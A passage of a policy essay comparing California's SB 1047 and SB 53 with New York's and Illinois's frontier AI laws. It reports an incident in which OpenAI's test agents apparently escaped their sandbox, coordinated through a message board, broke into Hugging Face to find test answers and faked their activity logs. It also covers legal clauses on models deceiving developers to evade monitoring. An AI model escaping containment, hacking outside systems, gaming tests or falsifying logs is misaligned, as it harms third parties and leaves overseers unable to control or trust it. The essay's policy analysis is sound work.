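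Arithmetic supports their warning. If a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20, it is worth taking when the danger has more than a 5% chance of being real. A legislature that first wants proof that the danger is more likely than not will fail to act when the chance is between 5% and 50%, even though the precaution is worth taking. If the precaution would avert a loss of only 1.5, however, it is worth taking only when the chance is above about 67%, and "more likely than not" is too low a standard. The right standard therefore depends on the stakes. But anybody can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough loss, so legislators need evidence about the size of the harm as well as its probability.

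The historical comparison is less conclusive. Tobacco companies disputed strong existing evidence, whereas in 2024 much of the evidence about catastrophic risks from AI did not exist yet. People who call for more research can also be sincere and turn out to be right, as with recombinant DNA.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks. They propose 15 regulatory goals to that end, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do much more to pursue them. Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to generate evidence. The remaining dispute is over who has to prove their case while the evidence is incomplete. Early versions of SB 1047 asked developers for reasonable assurance that their models were safe. Ball borrowed the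 phrase to ask legislators for reasonable assurance that the law was worth its cost.

Much of SB 1047 would have met even a strict version of the evidence-based standard, because it would have produced evidence. Test records, incident reports, audits and whistleblowers would have given the state information that only the companies had. But enforcing the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would have required judgements that nobody in 2024 could make with much confidence. Newsom could not sign one part and reject the other, because a California governor can veto individual items only when they appropriate money.

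### Which models the bill would have covered

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. It would have reached further into the development and internal use of models than the EU's AI Act clearly does. Its duties began before training, and a company would have had to assess a model before using it internally, even if it never sold the model. Its reporting rule had no exception for incidents during testing. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agent had hacked Hugging Face, Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But that bill would have required a report only if the model's training had passed both the compute and the cost thresholds.

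Many leading models would not have exceeded the bill's thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared ways of measuring AI progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a participant, noted that the statement does not rule out a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

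Newsom was therefore right to doubt that size was a reliable sign of danger, though not quite for the reason he gave, which concerned small, specialised systems. The models that would have escaped the bill include general-purpose ones from a leading developer that had learned to get more out of each computing operation.

Forecasters had mostly worried about the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Both problems can occur together, because ordinary models may cross the threshold as computing power grows, while more efficient training keeps some of the most capable ones below it.

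The bill's drafters expected the compute threshold to become outdated, so they told an agency to reset it. But the agency could not change the $100 million condition, which would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature passed another law. When computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, the bill's initial threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to $100 million. At that price, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations costs $50 million, so it would still have been exempt if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 in January 2027. If the price of computing then halved, a model would have needed at least 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, whatever threshold the agency chose.

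## SB 53: the transparency law of 2025 and its copies in New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, also by Scott Wiener. It made California the first American state with a law written specifically for frontier models. Developers choose their own precautions against catastrophe, but the largest developers must publish and follow theirs and report certain incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law's wording, including a compute threshold of 10^26 operations that some leading models now fall below.

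### The advice behind the law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), written by experts Newsom appointed after the veto, warned that early choices in designing and governing a technology create path dependence, meaning they shape what people can easily do later. Its example was the internet, which was first designed for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted each other. Engineers have spent decades adding the security it lacked. A poorly chosen legal definition can persist in the same way, so the warning is a reason to act early and to choose carefully what the first law fixes in place.

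The experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own safety practices. It then checks their claims by requiring disclosure, protecting whistleblowers, collecting incident reports and using outside evaluators. This addresses the part of the information problem caused by secrecy and postpones detailed safety rules until officials know enough to write them.

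Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing. In July he rewrote it around the experts' recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, attributed the new focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

### What developers must do

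The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The act concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the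 control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses.

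Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. SB 53 therefore covers models that a company uses but doesn't sell, while it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act does.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

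- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

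Only the deception clause covers incidents that have not yet caused harm. The act would not require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen its model weights if the theft had not yet hurt anyone.

The act also protects employees who warn the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings.

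But these rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of the act, so "illusion" is too strong. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law has much less protection.

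A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or truthfulness, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

### What Wiener gave up

SB 53 kept SB 1047's emphasis on catastrophic risk and published safety plans but dropped most of its stricter provisions:

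- the duty to secure a model, and to be able to shut it down, before training began
- the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk
- yearly outside audits
- the new oversight board and a state agency's power to reset the compute threshold
- reports within 72 hours, even of some incidents that caused no damage
- much larger penalties, based on the cost of training
- special protection for contractors and unpaid advisers

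Legislators removed further provisions before passing SB 53. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose model. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

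SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the state must mostly trust developers to comply. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

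Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further and describes the law as merely disclosing developers' intentions. That slightly understates the law, since a company can be penalized for breaking its published promises. But enforceable promises give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose company A promises outside testers four weeks with each new model and gives them three. Company B promises only to consider outside testing and gives testers one week. Only company A has broken the law, although it gave testers three times as long.

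A company can also change the promises in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes the precautions easy to correct, but leaves the corrections to the company. The state can object to a weaker framework only if the framework no longer covers what the act requires or the company misrepresents it.

### The first year

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published a framework for complying with it the month before, and other leading developers have published frameworks too. It is hard to tell how much the law changed, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. The main difference is that the law now requires developers to publish them.

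In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write their own rules, because a court would have to decide what OpenAI had meant by an ambiguous promise. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months.

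The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face was a more serious test of the law. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied.

The law's main purpose was to produce evidence, but nobody outside the government can say how many incidents developers have reported, because no official figures are public yet. The act exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services' duty to send anonymised yearly summaries to the legislature and the governor begins only on 1 January 2027.

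In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie assessment published in November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call SB 53 a critical first step. They think it can ease the evidence dilemma because it gathers information without committing the state to detailed rules. They say California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They also expect early decisions about how to apply the law, such as how much detail a framework needs, to influence the state's policy for years.

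The assessment is well informed, but its writers have ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, helped lead Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another co-writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services. This makes their criticisms more credible than their praise, particularly the criticism about incident reports.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the bill banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion in damage. *Guide to the RAISE Act* reports that penalties could reach $10 million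 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the original text with language from California's law.

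New York's amended act dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The original bill covered a model only if its training both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the amended act instead uses California's definition, which has no cost condition.

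But the final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than California's in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas California asks only how they "approach" it. They must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and pay for its work.

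New York's new office can make rules, including rules that require further reports or publications, so the state can correct gaps in disclosure without waiting for its legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. The New York act's most important omission is whistleblower protection.

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the two laws as meaningful but minor compared with how closely they now agree. Copying SB 53 did make New York's law weaker than the bill its legislature had passed. But New York might not otherwise have had a stronger law, because Hochul could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 gave her an alternative that another governor had already signed and that the largest companies were already preparing to follow.

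### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as part of an effort to build a national framework from state laws while Congress does nothing. The act has the same definitions and basic duties as the California and New York laws. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) confirms that it follows New York's 72-hour deadline for reports.

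Illinois adds a yearly outside audit of frontier developers from January 2028, which no other American law requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California had dropped this requirement twice, first when the governor vetoed SB 1047 and then during the passage of SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from tying the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A federal standard can substitute for the state's rules only if it requires similar audits.

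These audits fill the largest gap in SB 53, but they still mainly check whether a company kept its own promises. In the earlier example, an auditor would find that company A had given its testers three weeks instead of four, but company B, which promised almost nothing and tested least, would pass. None of the three states sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

The table compares the main provisions of the three laws:

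| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | Same | Same |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports of imminent danger | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to |
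| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regular official advice on updating the law | From January 2027, on definitions | From January 2028 | From January 2029 |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |

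Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the new law adds to a patchwork of state rules. Companies will have to track different deadlines and regulators, but one well-designed framework could probably satisfy all three states. Disclosure has won support from people usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

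Because their wording is uniform, the three states' laws also share mistakes. All three use the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so an incident that California does not count would probably not count in New York or Illinois either. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. All three states would have to change their rules to require reports of similar events.

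### Why the compute threshold ages

The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the federal government about models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already used the same threshold, and the three state laws adopted it from that bill.

Such a threshold becomes outdated partly because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would need only about 6.7 × 10^25 a year later, which is below the threshold, and about 1.7 × 10^25 by January 2028. The law would therefore not apply to some new models as dangerous as those it was written to cover.

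SB 53's drafters partly accepted this. They wanted to track the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they acknowledged in the act's findings that older or cheaper models may one day need another law. A fixed threshold would still cover the newest models if frontier developers kept using more computing power for each generation. But Kaplan disclosed that most 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations, which suggests that the threshold already misses some frontier models.

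#### What the law counts

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold and the law covers the model. But the figure for Claude models reportedly already includes reinforcement learning, so they stay below the threshold even by the law's method.

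The act also appears to count each model separately. Suppose the developer makes two versions of that original model and spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on each. Each version totals 9 × 10^25, so neither crosses the threshold, although the company has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations altogether.

Another gap comes from distillation, in which developers use a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. SB 53 does not specify whether to count the operations the large model uses to produce this output. New York's original bill explicitly addressed distilled models, but the amended act has no such provision.

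#### Whether other models keep a developer covered

A company that has ever trained a model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" one. Anthropic may well have done so with Mythos or Fable, whose training totals Kaplan did not give. Even then, the main duties would not cover its models below the threshold. The required framework and incident reports apply only to frontier models, and the release reports only to new frontier models. The act encourages developers to report incidents involving other models but does not require it.

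The whistleblower chapter is broader, protecting safety employees at a frontier developer who warn about any of the company's foundation models, whatever their size. If a Claude model below the threshold deceived its developer to escape monitoring, a safety employee could safely tell the Attorney General, but the company would have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

The gap may be small for now, since Anthropic already publishes detailed safety reports on its models. But SB 53 was meant to replace reliance on voluntary reporting. Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the law covers, because developers don't have to publish how many operations they used to train them. When a company releases a report on a new model, outsiders may not know whether the law required it.

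### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in 2025. They argued that the law should identify the companies at the frontier, for example by their spending on AI research and development, and regulate how they manage risk across all their work, including experiments and internal systems. A company could not escape regulation by training a model more efficiently or by splitting its work among several models.

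A spending threshold might miss a small company that builds something dangerous. A start-up that found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model could fall below it, just as it could fall below a compute threshold. Spending thresholds also need updating, and companies would argue about which engineers and computers count as AI research. The California Report was sceptical of thresholds based only on general features of a company, such as its size, because these reveal little about what the company is building. That objection applies less to spending on AI research.

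SB 53 already combines the two approaches, but its full set of duties applies only to companies that meet both tests. The revenue test can exclude a company with plenty of money but few sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded in 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would not have to publish a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

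A modest amendment would keep the existing test for which companies are frontier developers, but apply the duties to all of their foundation models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter already uses the necessary definition, so legislators would not have to write one. The amendment would cover most of the Claude models below the threshold, if Anthropic has trained at least one model above it. It would not cover a company whose models are all below the threshold.

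### Whether the threshold is locked in

To keep SB 53's definitions current, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both groups of developers. It must consult academics, companies and developers of open-source models, and prefer definitions that outsiders can check. It must also align its advice with any federal definition where that would serve the act's purposes.

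This makes mistakes easier to find, but not much easier to fix, because the department can only advise. A state agency would have reset the compute threshold itself under SB 1047, but under SB 53 the legislature has to pass another bill. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore normally change the law in January 2028. New York and Illinois would have to amend their own definitions separately.

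The threshold survived the repeal of the federal order that introduced it and spread to three states although its weaknesses were well known. Copying it was convenient for legislators and gave companies a single standard, as Pierson's theory of increasing returns would predict.

However, companies do not seem to have made many investments that depend on the threshold staying at 10^26 operations. They have spent money on writing frameworks, testing models and setting up reporting systems, all of which would still be useful if the threshold fell. A large developer would have to pay to extend these systems to more of its models. The companies with the most to lose are those with revenue above $500 million and no model above 10^26 operations, since a lower threshold could bring them under the law for the first time.

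No legislature has yet tried to change the threshold and failed. Removing the Attorney General's power to update a definition made the law harder to correct, but that happened before the law passed. The evidence so far shows that the rule spread because it was easy to copy, but not yet that it is locked in. Legislators' response to the department's first recommendations will be a much better test of lock-in, especially if companies oppose a lower threshold.

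A federal copy of SB 53 would probably be harder to correct. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that California has shown it is ready to revisit its law, and that Congress could not be expected to do the same. Congress still has not repealed the 180-day email rule of 1986. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he also presented it as a blueprint for other states. A law with acknowledged gaps is easier to defend when the same legislature meets every year and expects to return to the subject.

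The danger would be greatest if the federal law also displaced, or "preempted", state law. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law in that case. If Congress adopted the 10^26 threshold and barred states from setting a stricter one, California could still identify a mistake in the threshold through its yearly recommendations, but its legislature could no longer fix it.

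## California after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

SB 53 had been in force for six and a half months when Hugging Face, the platform for AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

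Pho reported for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving notes for each other, and that 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's later lawsuit. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

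Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases of health information and into critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

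### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August a state Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The attack is not known to have hurt anybody or caused catastrophic damage, so only the law's deception clause could have applied.

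It is less clear whether that clause applied. An independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception. KQED reports that this exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking. The state's better argument is that the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though a lawyer could argue either way about whether it did.

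METR's report came out in late August, after Snow testified, so the state may have reached its view without this evidence. The state still held that view in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. If it also sent the state a voluntary report under SB 53, that report would be confidential.

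A duty to report the July attack would have added little, because Hugging Face published the news itself within days. Reports of earlier trouble would have been more useful. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before it disclosed the attack. If the law had required reports of escapes that hurt nobody, the state might have heard about the problem in time to prevent the attack.

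The first yearly summary of incident reports, due after 1 January 2027, may not fill this gap. SB 53 bars the state from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The summary could also omit the best-known incident of the year, since nobody had to report it.

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An outsider cannot tell whether a company that sends no reports has had no qualifying incidents or has broken the law.

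### A lawsuit under older laws

On 3 August a coalition of 15 other states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law in force at the time. The coalition instead asserted that OpenAI might have broken general consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

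California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by early September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, order the company to change them, and make it give up any profits from them.

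In its complaint, California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the further accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

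OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

#### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and neither Boone nor Johnson reports a claim under that law. But an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so Bonta could still use SB 53 to support this one. A developer that breaks its published safety framework violates SB 53, and the complaint already alleges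 that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

The older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for penalties that are small for a company of OpenAI's size, whereas in a nuisance case a court can order the company to change how it tests its models. The nuisance section, which dates from 1872, has no compute threshold that could become outdated and no list of incidents that could be incomplete. In that respect, it avoids rule lock-in better than any of the recent AI laws.

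General laws also have drawbacks. A nuisance suit usually starts after something has gone wrong, and developers cannot look up in advance what a judge will consider adequate. It can also take many years. A group of Californian cities and counties sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If Bonta's suit took a quarter as long, the court would be ruling on test environments several generations out of date.

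### From the hearing to the November recommendations

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It now wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

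OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not another escape that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It also would not cover an agent that faked its logs without threatening an outsider. A regulator would most want to hear about incidents like these, because they can give warning of an attack before anyone outside the company is harmed.

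Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode AI, found it "a little funny" that OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53. But he welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. California's legislature had only days left in its session, and in November the 15-day reporting window was still in place.

#### The September order and two laws on auditors

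Governor Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September, 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes it, the order asked a group of experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws, including ways to shut down a dangerous model. It also told state agencies to speed up work on two laws that Newsom had recently signed:

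- SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk.
- AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so the incidents of 2026 did not inspire the bills but may have helped them pass. The two laws should make qualified auditors easier to find, but the November recommendations are what would make frontier developers use those auditors.

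#### What the experts recommended

The state published its recommendations on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. Under them, California rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, and developers would have to show that they could shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

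The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to report more kinds of critical safety incidents, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The experts also want California to license auditors and to revoke the licence of any that lack independence or technical skill. They suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why this might help. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that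 auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies because they want to be invited back.

None of these recommendations is law. Newsom leaves office in January, so he could endorse them without having to get them through the legislature. His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He did not mention state-set standards or a cap on recursive self-improvement in that pledge. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Anthropic has welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, which is not the same as supporting a particular bill.

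### The recommendations compared with SB 1047

Much of what the experts recommended had already been in SB 1047:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Developers choose their own precautions | The state sets a baseline |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | None required | Independent testing from training to deployment |
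| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty | Developer must show it can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Ordinary incident reports | 72 hours, even for some incidents without damage | 15 days, mostly after serious harm | 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Special whistleblower protection | Includes contractors and unpaid advisers | Only certain safety employees | Adds contractors and former employees |
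| Recursive self-improvement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Power to cap it, and disclosure of the computing power used |
| CalCompute, a public computing service | Only if the legislature funds it | Same idea, still short of funds | A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors |

Outside checks, a duty to be able to shut models down, and fast reporting have all returned. In between, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law did not require them to have that ability.

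Newsom's office has not conceded that the veto was a mistake. When Mission Local asked about it in September, a spokesperson replied that Newsom had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks the federal government is better placed to regulate AI.

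#### What two years of evidence changed

In 2024, the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 called its concerns "hypothetical". In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that risks once thought hypothetical had become serious, documented concerns, citing unauthorised access to outside databases as an example. That evidence made it easier to justify rules for models still in testing. But SB 1047 had already included such rules, so for these provisions the incidents mainly changed what politicians were willing to support.

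Waiting may have improved some other provisions. The experts want the state to set a baseline for all AI companies, which would avoid the compute and cost thresholds that many leading models would now fall below. The limits METR accepted gave legislators a concrete reason to worry about auditors whom companies choose themselves. The Governor and the Attorney General have also now both said they are concerned about recursive self-improvement, which SB 1047 did not mention.

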